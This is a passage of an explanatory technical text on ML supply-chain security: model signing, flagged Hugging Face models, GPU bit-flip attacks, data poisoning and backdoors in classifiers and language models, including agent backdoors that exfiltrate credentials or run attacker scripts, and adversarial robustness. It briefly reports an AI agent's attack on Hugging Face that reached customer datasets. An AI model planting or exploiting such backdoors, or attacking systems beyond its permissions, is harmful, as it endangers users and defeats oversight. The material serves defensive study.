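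Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that a single signature covers a list of all the files in a bundle, which can include weights, configuration files and datasets. The signature sits in a separate file, so a publisher doesn't have to repackage the model. Organisations can use their existing keys and certificates or sign through Sigstore. The format has room for extra information, but this was not yet supported when they wrote. OpenSSF planned to work with the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, on adding details such as training data sources and the hardware used.

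Some publishers have adopted the format. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025. That autumn, Sigstore still labelled its software for signing and checking models, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), an alpha release.

Signature checking is weaker than signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how models reach the servers that run them, found that enforcement is still manual when models are downloaded. Red Hat distributes a tool that can check a model's signature before the model starts, but operators have to install it and mark which models it applies to. Signing by NVIDIA or anyone else doesn't protect the company's mail server unless the server checks the signatures.

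Publishers also often sign only some of a model's files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through files that publishers commonly leave unsigned, such as the templates that wrap a user's message before a language model receives it. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but publishers on open registries rarely do this because they expect users to want to edit templates and configuration files. OMS can already cover these files, so publishers leave them out mostly out of habit.

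Many people run quantised models, whose weights have been rounded to fewer bits to save memory. Rounding changes the file, so the signature on the original no longer matches. Somebody can sign the rounded copy, but that signature alone doesn't show that the copy is a faithful quantisation of the original. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this the "verifiability gap".

### Flagged models in public code

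To find out how much developers check the public models they use, Nguyen and colleagues studied 16,977 Hugging Face models that an automatic scanner had flagged by January 2026. The list came from a database run by Protect AI, a security company whose scan results Hugging Face displays. The researchers searched the code-sharing site GitHub for each model's exact name. They also looked for software packages from the projects that used the models, for new models made by training the flagged ones further, and for Spaces, the web applications that Hugging Face hosts.

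| Where the flagged models appeared | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| Projects that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Models trained further from them | 136 (0.8%) | 419 models, of which 43 were also flagged |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

One sentiment classifier, which judges whether a text is positive or negative, had about 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 repositories and 82 Spaces. People had trained 24 other models from it, and only four of these had moved to safetensors.

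A flag means that the scanner classified something in the model as dangerous, but scanners make mistakes, so a flagged model isn't necessarily malicious. The flagged model with the most references, 976, is a tiny model from Hugging Face itself that developers mainly use in automated tests. As Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, a model's name in a repository also doesn't show that anyone ever loaded the model.

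Confirmed malware seems to be much rarer than flags. In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026), researchers ran 77,974 models from Hugging Face under observation. Their tool flagged 23, or about one in 3,400, and they confirmed by hand that all 23 were malicious. Protect AI's database had covered 1.4 million repositories by April 2025, so its 16,977 flags amount to at most about one in 80. The two groups of models differ, and the researchers did not inspect the unflagged models by hand, so they may have missed some malware. Still, the 3,757 models in public code should not be counted as 3,757 attacks.

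Nguyen and colleagues then examined how developers' code handles the flagged models. They kept only non-test Python files, which left 1,156 files in 817 of the 5,040 repositories. They converted each file into a graph of how data and decisions flow through the program, then used an algorithm to find patterns that recurred around the model's name. After removing duplicates, they had 195 patterns. Some passed the name directly to a loading function, while others first put it in a variable, passed it through one of the developer's own functions, or checked a condition.

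None of the patterns included a hash check or any other check of provenance. Most of the conditions dealt with practical matters, such as whether the model was already on disk.

The method looks for common patterns, which weakens this finding. The algorithm returned the 50 most frequent structures for each software library, so it could miss a check that only a few projects perform. The researchers also removed most text values from the graphs, so the graphs might not show whether a developer followed Hugging Face's recommendation to fix the download to one exact version by giving its identifier. A company could also check models in its deployment system, outside the code that Nguyen and colleagues analyzed.

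Even so, most developers plausibly check nothing, since the tools don't require it. By default, Hugging Face's dataset-loading library doesn't compare downloaded files with their expected hashes. Nguyen and colleagues also found 554 places where code loaded a flagged model in a way relevant to its flagged weakness, and in 553 of them they judged that the matching safeguard was missing or switched off. This may overstate the danger somewhat, because they counted an option as missing if the developer had not set it, and the default can be the safe setting.

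Developers have better tools for checking ordinary software than for checking models. They can pin every package to a known hash and get an automatic warning when one has a published vulnerability. Nguyen and colleagues suggest adding similar warnings to the few Hugging Face functions that many libraries use to download models. This could bring the warnings to thousands of projects whose developers never look at scan results.

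### Registries as a point of failure

A public registry stores the files, displays the publisher's name and often reports the scan results. An intruder with enough access could compromise all three at once. After the break-in of July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models and said that checks had found its software supply chain clean. Schneier's later account, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), says that the intruder accessed five customer datasets and affected no customer-facing models.

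Users who rely only on the registry have to trust investigations like these. A publisher's signature gives them an independent check, provided the publisher keeps the private key outside the registry. The signature also helps when an intruder steals the publisher's password or access token. An intruder with a token that permits uploads could replace a model under the publisher's name, but couldn't produce the publisher's signature for it. Techzine reported that, in an earlier incident, someone accessed some secrets stored for Hugging Face Spaces without authorisation, and the company revoked a number of tokens.

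Users also have to know whose signature to expect. Attackers sometimes publish models under names that closely resemble those of popular models, and they can validly sign these models with their own keys.

### Changes in memory

A server normally checks a model when loading it. The server then copies the weights into the memory of a graphics processor, the chip that does most of the arithmetic, and may use that copy for weeks. If something changes the weights in memory, the file on the disk stays the same, so its hash still matches.

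Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), at the University of Toronto, showed that one user of a shared NVIDIA graphics processor can alter another user's model by causing memory faults. In their experiment, called GPUHammer, changing a single bit reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. One bit can have this effect because computers store a weight in a form of scientific notation, and a change in the exponent can turn a small number into an enormous one. In a later experiment, a language model's accuracy fell from 80% to zero, according to heise online's *GPUBreach*.

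The main defence is error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can detect and repair faults. After the 2025 experiment, NVIDIA urged customers to turn it on (The Hacker News, 2025). Lin and colleagues found that it can slow models by up to 10%. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* describes a 2026 experiment called GPUThor, in which error correction greatly reduced the faults but occasionally replaced a faulty value with another wrong one.

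These attacks require the attacker to run programs on the same graphics processor as the victim. This is a realistic threat for a company that rents part of a processor from a cloud service, but much less so for one that runs its filter on its own machine and doesn't share it.

An operator could easily notice a fall from 80% to 0.1% by regularly testing the model on a few hundred files with known answers. A change that affected only a handful of files would probably pass such a test. To catch it, the operator would have to hash the weights in memory and compare the result with a hash taken just after a verified load, but the model could still give wrong answers between checks.

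## Model integrity: whether training taught the model what its owner intended

A model can be tested, approved and signed and still contain a backdoor. Suppose an attacker slips poisoned files into the training data for a company's email attachment filter. The company then trains, tests, approves and signs the filter, and the mail server runs exactly the approved file. The filter still lets through any malicious attachment whose metadata contains a certain string, because it learned to do so from the poisoned files.

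This filter has file integrity but lacks *behavioural integrity*, which requires that nobody has planted behaviour the owner did not intend.

### What the owner intended

The company has no full specification of the right answers, so what it "intended" isn't obvious. If "intended" just meant "correct", each of the filter's 20 daily misses would violate integrity, and the concept of behavioural integrity would add nothing to that of predictive quality.

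A better approach is to compare the filter with the one that the same training procedure would have produced from data nobody had tampered with. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines backdoors in much this way, relative to an honest training algorithm. The company then doesn't need a full specification, because the filter it intended is the one its chosen procedure would have produced from that data, including any ordinary mistakes.

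An accidental flaw in training data can have the same effect as a planted one. Suppose 200 training files are all harmless and all come from one accounting program, which writes its name into their metadata. The filter may learn to treat that name as a sign that a file is harmless, and anyone who notices can add the name to malware. If an attacker had submitted the same 200 files on purpose, training could have produced the same weights. Microsoft points out that both malicious activity and benign failures can produce backdoor-like behaviour. NIST's 2025 taxonomy cites a result that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features unless the defender makes further assumptions about the attack.

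Inspecting the model therefore can't always show whether it has behavioural integrity, because an accidental weakness and a planted one may differ only in their origin. The origin also affects what the company should do next. If the weakness was an accident, the company can collect malicious files that contain the program's name and retrain the model. If it was planted, somebody already knows about it and may be using it, and whoever supplied the poisoned training files may have supplied others.

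### How poisoning plants a behaviour

Training changes the weights to reduce the average loss over all the examples, regardless of who contributed them. In *targeted poisoning*, an attacker uses this to change the model's answer on a few chosen inputs. For example, an attacker who controls some labels could add several near-copies of one piece of malware, all labelled harmless. The model learns to classify that malware as harmless, and its answers on other files barely change because few of them resemble the malware.

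*Backdoor poisoning* uses a trigger that the attacker can later add to any input. In 2017, in the earliest example NIST's taxonomy gives, researchers put a small patch on some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they had chosen. No other image had the patch, so a model could reduce its loss on the poisoned images by associating the patch with that class, without losing accuracy on the rest.

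Attackers often can't choose the labels, for example when a company labels submitted files with anti-virus software. In a clean-label attack, the attacker submits harmless files that contain the trigger. Every label is correct, but the filter may learn to treat the trigger as evidence that a file is harmless. The attacker can then add the trigger to malware. Such attacks usually need more poisoned examples than attacks that control the labels. According to NIST, researchers have demonstrated them against classifiers for Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps.

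NIST considers poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world, because the attacker needs some control over training. Its documented cases include Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted in less than 24 hours in 2016, and campaigns that sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Both systems kept learning from the public after release. (Poisoning that lowers accuracy overall is easier to notice, since the usual performance figures fall.)

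### Why a clean test misses a backdoor

Suppose 200 of the 2 million files in the filter's training set (0.01%) are poisoned. The company then tests the filter on 10,000 clean files, which may be malicious or harmless but don't contain the trigger. The filter does just as well as one trained without the poison, and would do so even on a million clean files, because its backdoor activates only when a file contains the trigger.

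Setting aside test files at random from the collected data wouldn't help much. A sample of 10,000 would contain one poisoned file on average, and there is a 37% chance that it would contain none. Even if the sample included a poisoned file, its label would be "harmless", so when the filter classified the file as harmless, the company would record a correct answer.

### How much poison a language model needs

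Researchers used to measure the poison in a language model's training data as a percentage. This made large models look safer, since an attacker would have to write and plant an enormous amount of text to reach even 0.1% of their training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than the percentage in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

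The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Half of the configurations used about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for efficient training. The rest used only the two smaller model sizes, with either half or double that amount of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text at random. Each document contained a trigger followed by gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

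The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant noticeably degraded text, and 250 documents produced increases of over 200. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models trained on the standard amount of text, and 0.00016% for the largest.

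Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they taught an existing model to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned models (trained them further on a smaller dataset) to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. In one of the fine-tuning experiments, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

These behaviours are fairly simple, and none of the models trained from scratch had more than 13 billion weights. The study also didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining, the initial training on a large amount of text, survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

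Follow-up work in 2026 also suggests that the absolute number of poisoned examples matters, but that the figure of 250 may not apply as generally. *SilentCall* (2026) found that this number again determined whether fine-tuned agents acquired a backdoor. The backdoor made an agent send out credentials when the system date was in 2026, without changing its visible reply to the user. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and on how far its training has progressed.

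In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives later training. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining set, then used three stages of clean training to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's script. One trigger was a rare string, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could occur naturally on that company's machines.

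The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command.

| Model size (weights) | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting the best of 32 attempts favours the attacker, but an agent in regular use might well encounter the same trigger many times. On an ordinary set of command-line tasks, the poisoned models produced the command 0.0% of the time. Their scores on general tests were within a point of the unpoisoned models'.

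This backdoor seems to require many more poisoned documents than the gibberish backdoor does. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, a 200th of the original amount, the largest model produced the command for only 1.4% of prompts with the rare string. A comparable model trained with the full amount did so for 20.0%. The 1.4% figure is uncertain because it comes from a single training run, but 2,500 documents is ten times the number that was enough for the gibberish backdoor.

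It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested whether text planted in simulated public discussions could make models favour one of two named entities. After instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, about 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million weights, but less than 15% remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend. The results may differ because a general preference affects ordinary answers, so later training can correct it, whereas a backdoor's trigger never appears in clean training data.

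### Undetectable backdoors

These attackers could only add data. Goldwasser and colleagues considered a stronger attacker, who trains the model for somebody else. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company could secretly tell applicants, for a fee, how to change a few digits of their application so that the model approves it.

Their definition compares two training procedures. The honest one produces a model h. The malicious one produces a model h̃ and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ that gets the opposite answer:

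h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

Here, 1 means approval and −1 means refusal. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved different results depending on what the inspector can see:

- An inspector who can only query the model cannot detect a backdoor based on digital signatures. The malicious trainer adds a signature check to the model, which changes the answer when part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. This works for any model, assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). Most cryptography depends on this assumption.
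- An inspector who has the weights and the training data cannot detect certain backdoors in two simple kinds of network. These proofs assume that particular mathematical problems are hard, including lattice problems that cryptographers use for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

One of the simple networks has the form

h(x) = sign( Σ w_i cos(2π(g_i·x + b_i)) )

The honest procedure draws the vectors g_i and the shifts b_i at random and learns only the weights w_i from the data. The attacker draws the g_i from a slightly different distribution, chosen so that adding a secret vector to x changes the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn. This reverses the sign of each term and therefore of the sum. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving one of the hard problems. The attacker can use the algorithm and data the bank specified and tamper only with the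 random numbers, so the bank would find nothing by auditing the data.

The theorem proves undetectability only for some backdoors. The version in which the inspector sees the weights covers networks with one hidden layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether it extends to other popular training methods. They also thought that backdoors planted by poisoning data would probably be detectable.

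In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves a related limit on attackers who can only poison data. Suppose the rule for what counts as a trigger influences training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If training plants the backdoor, the training procedure has learned that rule from the examples. A defender with as many labelled examples, some with triggers and some without, could run the same procedure and learn the rule too. This is consistent with the earlier theorem, because the attacker in that theorem manipulates random numbers or weights. But to get the labelled examples, the company would have to know which files contain triggers, and usually it doesn't even know that it has a backdoor.

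### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. They compare this to washing hands, which removes germs without anyone first checking for them.

The approach comes from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 20 and 30 safely, we can pick a random number, say 47, and use the program to compute 20 + 47, which is 67, and 30 − 47, which is 83 modulo 100. We then use it to add 67 and 83, which gives 50. Each calculation has effectively random inputs, so the chance that any of the three is wrong is at most 45%. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even if 20 + 30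 is one of the faulty inputs.

The method relies on knowing how the right answers to different questions are related. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that versions of it work when the true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other well-structured functions. These versions need no assumption about the suspect model beyond what can be checked directly. Nobody knows of such a structure for malicious attachments, so the company can't yet use the method on its filter.

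The 2022 paper proposed a more widely applicable defence, which adds random noise to several copies of an input and averages the model's answers. This neutralises backdoors that need only a small change to the input. An attacker who knows how much noise the defender adds can design a backdoor that uses a larger change, and the defender can add only so much noise before the model becomes useless on ordinary inputs. The 2024 paper adds that an attacker who wants the wrong answer on a particular input can also corrupt the model's answers on all nearby inputs, so that averaging still returns the wrong answer.

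### Data provenance and filtering

Provenance records help a company avoid doubtful sources and trace problems in its data. Marshall and colleagues ask developers whether they could trace bad data to where it entered the dataset. Without records, poisoning can be very cheap. The 2026 survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large public image dataset, for about $60. The dataset lists web addresses from which users download the images, so anyone who takes over an address can change what later users receive. Users could detect the change by comparing the images they download against hashes of the originals.

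Attackers can poison training data even when it comes from a reputable source. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of one widely used training set.

Data filtering is meant to remove poisoned examples before training, for instance by finding those that produce unusual values inside a model. NIST reports that filtering works better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data. Some filtering methods failed against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers, the kind of attack our company should worry about most. Hu and colleagues found that ordinary-looking prose planted their backdoor more effectively than imitation conversations with an agent, and such prose has fewer features that a filter could detect.

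Filtering is harder still because the number of poisoned documents an attack needs is nearly constant. Suppose, based on the gibberish experiment, that an attack fails if no more than 100 poisoned documents remain. The filter then has to remove 60% of the poisoned documents if the attacker plants 250, but 99.6% if the attacker plants 25,000. False alarms matter less at this stage than they do for incoming mail. If the company wrongly discarded 1% of its 2 million training files, it would lose about 20,000 harmless or correctly labelled examples, which is probably tolerable unless they include most examples of a rare file type.

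Some defences guarantee a limit on the effect of poisoned data without trying to identify it. One divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote of their outputs. If the company trained 1,000 filters on 2,000 files each, 200 poisoned files could affect at most 200 filters. A file that 750 filters would have classified as malicious without the poisoning would still get at least 550 votes, a majority. But each filter would probably be less accurate because it would learn from only a thousandth of the data. The approach also looks impractical for large language models.

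### Scanning a finished model

A company that downloads a model usually can't inspect the training data, but it can scan the model for backdoors. Older scanners search for a trigger, a small pattern that reliably changes a classifier's answers. Most were designed for image classifiers and assume the trigger is fixed.

In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* announced research towards a practical scanner that finds backdoors in language models without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output and flagged none of 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In a harder test on six models that had learned to write insecure code, the scanner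 reconstructed a working trigger for most.

These are good results from a small test. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have a 5.5% chance of flagging none of 13 clean models. If the measured rates are right and any backdoor resembles those in the test, a clean scan makes a backdoor about eight times less likely.

A scanner doesn't always have to find the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could set off the backdoors it studied. But Souly and colleagues' language-switching models mostly ignored similar-looking triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Its method ranked phrases like "you are now deployed" first. None of them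 set off the backdoor, but an investigator could have used them as a lead.

Finding a trigger also isn't enough to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched language after a trigger. Some internal features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly, but they didn't necessarily control the switch. Removing other features suppressed it.

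### Retraining

Further training on clean data, the obvious remedy, weakens some backdoors but barely affects others. In Souly and colleagues' language-switching experiment, it slowly weakened the backdoor. Hu and colleagues' strongest backdoor hardly changed after the models had learned to follow instructions, with success rates of 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% after the three stages. In *IU* (2026), three common removal methods, including further training and pruning (deleting parts of the network), mostly weakened a backdoor in image classifiers by less than 5%.

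Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone, including a malicious trainer, can convert a neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but doesn't change at all under gradient descent, the standard training method.

Specialised training may remove backdoors better than ordinary fine-tuning. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments with targeted latent adversarial training, in which researchers disturb a model's internal activations and train it to behave well anyway. This improved backdoor removal even when the researchers didn't know the trigger, but it doesn't guarantee that a model is free of backdoors.

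The most reliable option is to retrain from new random weights without the poisoned data, which requires knowing roughly where that data came from. If the company has recorded who submitted each training file, and the 200 poisoned files came from a contributor who supplied 50,000, it can drop all 50,000 and retrain on the remaining 97.5%. A firm that built its mail assistant on another company's language model can't do this, because it doesn't have the original training data and usually can't afford to repeat the training.

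## Robustness: whether the model stays correct when inputs are changed

A model that nobody has tampered with can still get altered inputs wrong. Suppose the company's attachment filter has both file integrity and behavioural integrity, and catches 98% of the malicious files that arrive on an ordinary day. An attacker with one malicious file wants to know whether some change to the file would get it past the filter.

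### Ordinary risk and robust risk

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives the standard definitions. The *risk* of a model f is its average error on unaltered inputs:

R(f) = E[ 1{f(x) ≠ y} ]

Here y is the right answer for input x, the term 1{…} equals 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right, and E takes the average over the inputs the model receives. *Robust risk* replaces each input with the worst version of it that an attacker could make:

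R_robust(f) = E[ max over x′ in S(x) of 1{f(x′) ≠ y} ]

S(x) contains x and the specified changed versions of it. In Tramèr, S(x) is every input within a distance ε of x. Robust risk counts x as an error if any input in S(x) fools the model, and the attacker can choose a different change for each x. Robust accuracy is 1 minus robust risk, and it cannot exceed ordinary accuracy because S(x) includes x.

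For the filter, let S(x) be all the ways of adding up to 10 kilobytes of padding to a malicious file x. Suppose that for 600 of the 980 malicious files the filter catches each day, at least one choice of padding would get the file through. The filter's accuracy on the day's 1,000 malicious files is 98%, but its robust accuracy is 38%.

These figures mean little without the set S. Robust accuracy may be close to 98% if the attacker can add only 100 bytes, but close to zero if the attacker can also compress or encrypt the program. S must also include only changes that leave the right answer unchanged. It should exclude deleting the malicious code from a file, for example, because the filter would then be correct to let the file through.

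### Accidental noise and deliberate changes

Files and images also change by accident. Mail programs re-encode attachments, and cameras produce grainy pictures in poor light. A model can handle these random changes very well and still be easy to attack, because an attacker searches for changes that cause errors.

Suppose that for each of the 600 vulnerable files, only one padding in 10,000 works. If a faulty program added random padding to every attachment, the filter would miss about one extra malicious file every 17 days, and its measured accuracy would stay at 98%. An attacker who tried 10,000 random paddings on one of those files would have a 63% chance of finding one that works. An attacker with a copy of the filter could use its weights to work out which bytes to change, and would probably need far fewer attempts.

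Testing a model on randomly altered inputs measures its robustness to accidental changes, but the tester has to search for the most damaging change to measure robustness to an attacker.

### How small a change fools an image classifier

Most of this research uses images, because it is easy to define a small change to an image. The usual test set is CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, which are the colour values of its pixels. Researchers typically let the attacker change every number by up to 8, which they write as ε = 8/255. People often can't see such a change.

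*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) reports that an ordinary model correctly classified 95.09% of unaltered photographs, but 0.14% when an attacker could change them by up to 4/255. The table shows accuracy at increasing levels of permitted change for four models with the same basic design.

| Training | Unaltered | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
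|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.09% | 57.86% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| Against changes of 4/255 | 88.51% | 83.92% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| Against changes of 8/255 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% |
| Hou and Liu's adjustable model | 93.85% | 87.46% | 80.49% | 66.36% | 45.16% |

Robustness to changes of one size carries over poorly to larger ones. The model trained against changes of up to 4/255 loses almost half its robust accuracy when the attacker can make changes of up to 8/255. It also makes more mistakes on unaltered photographs than the ordinary model does, which is common with this kind of training.

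Hou and Liu's model takes the expected size of the change as an extra input and adjusts its calculations to match. It worked well on CIFAR-10, but on a harder set of images their larger adjustable network reached only 21.82% accuracy against changes of size 8/255, compared with 39.61% for a network trained for that size alone. An operator also has to choose the expected size without knowing what an attacker will do, although Hou and Liu report that their model still performs well when the chosen size doesn't match the attack.

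### Adversarial training

The robust models in the table come from *adversarial training*, which means attacking the model during training and teaching it the right answers to the altered inputs. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the adversarial version as

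minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where δ is the change to the image and L is the loss. Nobody can check every possible δ, so the training program searches for a bad one:

1. It starts with a small random change to the photograph.
2. It calculates, for each of the 3,072 numbers, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. It moves every number a small step in the harmful direction (2/255 in Bartoldson and colleagues' experiments), and cuts back any total change that exceeds 8/255.
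4. After ten such steps, it adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered photograph.

The program then does the same for other photographs. It repeats the search as training updates the weights, because the worst change for the old weights may be harmless to the new ones. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that each round of this training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary round.

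The same idea would work for the attachment filter, but it would be harder to apply because moving every byte of a program a little in the harmful direction would normally break it. The company would have to search only among changes that leave the malware working, such as padding, and the filter might remain vulnerable to any kind of change the company left out.

Adversarial training doesn't provide a proof that a model is robust, but Tramèr calls it the only empirical defence against adversarial examples that has held up over time. Researchers have broken many of the others with stronger attacks.

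### The best results so far

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy against changes of 8/255. It tests them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. In April 2026 the best model was still Bartoldson and colleagues' from 2024, with a robust accuracy of 73.71% and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered photographs. A well-known adversarially trained model from 2018 has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, and an ordinary model has 0.0%.

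Tramèr's paper gave a higher figure, about 79%, as the best result in 2022, but that was for changes of 4/255, so the best result has not worsened since. A model's robust accuracy at 4/255 must be at least as high as at 8/255, because any photograph it classifies correctly under every change up to 8/255 is also safe from smaller changes. The leading model's accuracy at 4/255 probably exceeds 79%, since Hou and Liu's model, trained against 8/255, gained over 22 points when they halved the permitted change. The comparison would still be somewhat unfair, because the 79% excluded models trained on extra data and the leading model used 300 million synthetic images.

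All these scores are upper limits. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that a photograph counts as safe if the attacks fail, although a stronger attack might succeed. Stronger attacks have lowered several scores on the leaderboard. One model scored 75.28% against the standard attacks but 73.10% against an attack adapted to its design, which put it below the current leader. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, still lists that model as the most robust, with the uncorrected figure. Another model fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when researchers reused adversarial examples they had made for the model it was based on.

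A perfect robustness score may be impossible. Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of many sizes on datasets of varying size and quality, then fitted a formula that predicted robustness would level off near 90%. They also showed people some of the altered photographs that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy would be about 90% too. In roughly a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted, so a photograph labelled "horse", for example, might no longer look like a horse.

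The human study was small, but it suggests that the right benchmark for 73.71% is about 90%, not 100%. Closing even that gap through scale alone looks impractical. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that it would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the most powerful processors then available.

Salvatore and colleagues offer a reason the gap is so hard to close. They started with random noise and adjusted it until a network was over 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. Across many such images made for an ordinary network, they found variation in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible independent directions, while real photographs of one class varied in only about 10. The images that the network confidently classifies as cats therefore fill almost the whole space of possible images, so a photograph of a truck is never far from one of them.

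This account predicts that networks with fewer such directions should be more robust, and the researchers found that pattern across 18 networks. However, this correlation doesn't show that training a network to have fewer such directions would make it robust.

### Certification by randomised smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to turn any classifier into one with a certificate that no change to the input within a certain distance will alter its answer.

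Like the noise defence against backdoors, the method runs the classifier on many noisy copies of the input, and it returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation σ for every number in the image. Let p_A be the probability of the most common answer under this noise and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every change whose length is less than

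R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, 90% of a bell curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its centre, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

Adding a change δ to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The proof considers the classifier, among those that fit these probabilities, for which this shift lowers the probability of the original answer the most. That classifier has a flat boundary between the two answers, at right angles to δ, and the probability falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − (length of δ)/σ). In the example, it reaches one half, the point at which the majority could flip, when δ has length 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. For any other classifier with the same initial probabilities,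 the original answer remains at least as likely after the shift.

Length here means straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. With colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to a length of 0.64 can change one value by 163 steps out of 255, or 1,000 values by about 5 steps each. If the attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph equally, the guarantee holds for changes of up to just under 3/255 each. The certificate in this example therefore doesn't cover the 4/255 and 8/255 attacks in the earlier tests.

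Cohen and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, a much harder collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. In the table, certified accuracy is the share of photographs that the classifier labels correctly with a guarantee of at least the given radius.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
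| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The certificate has several limits:

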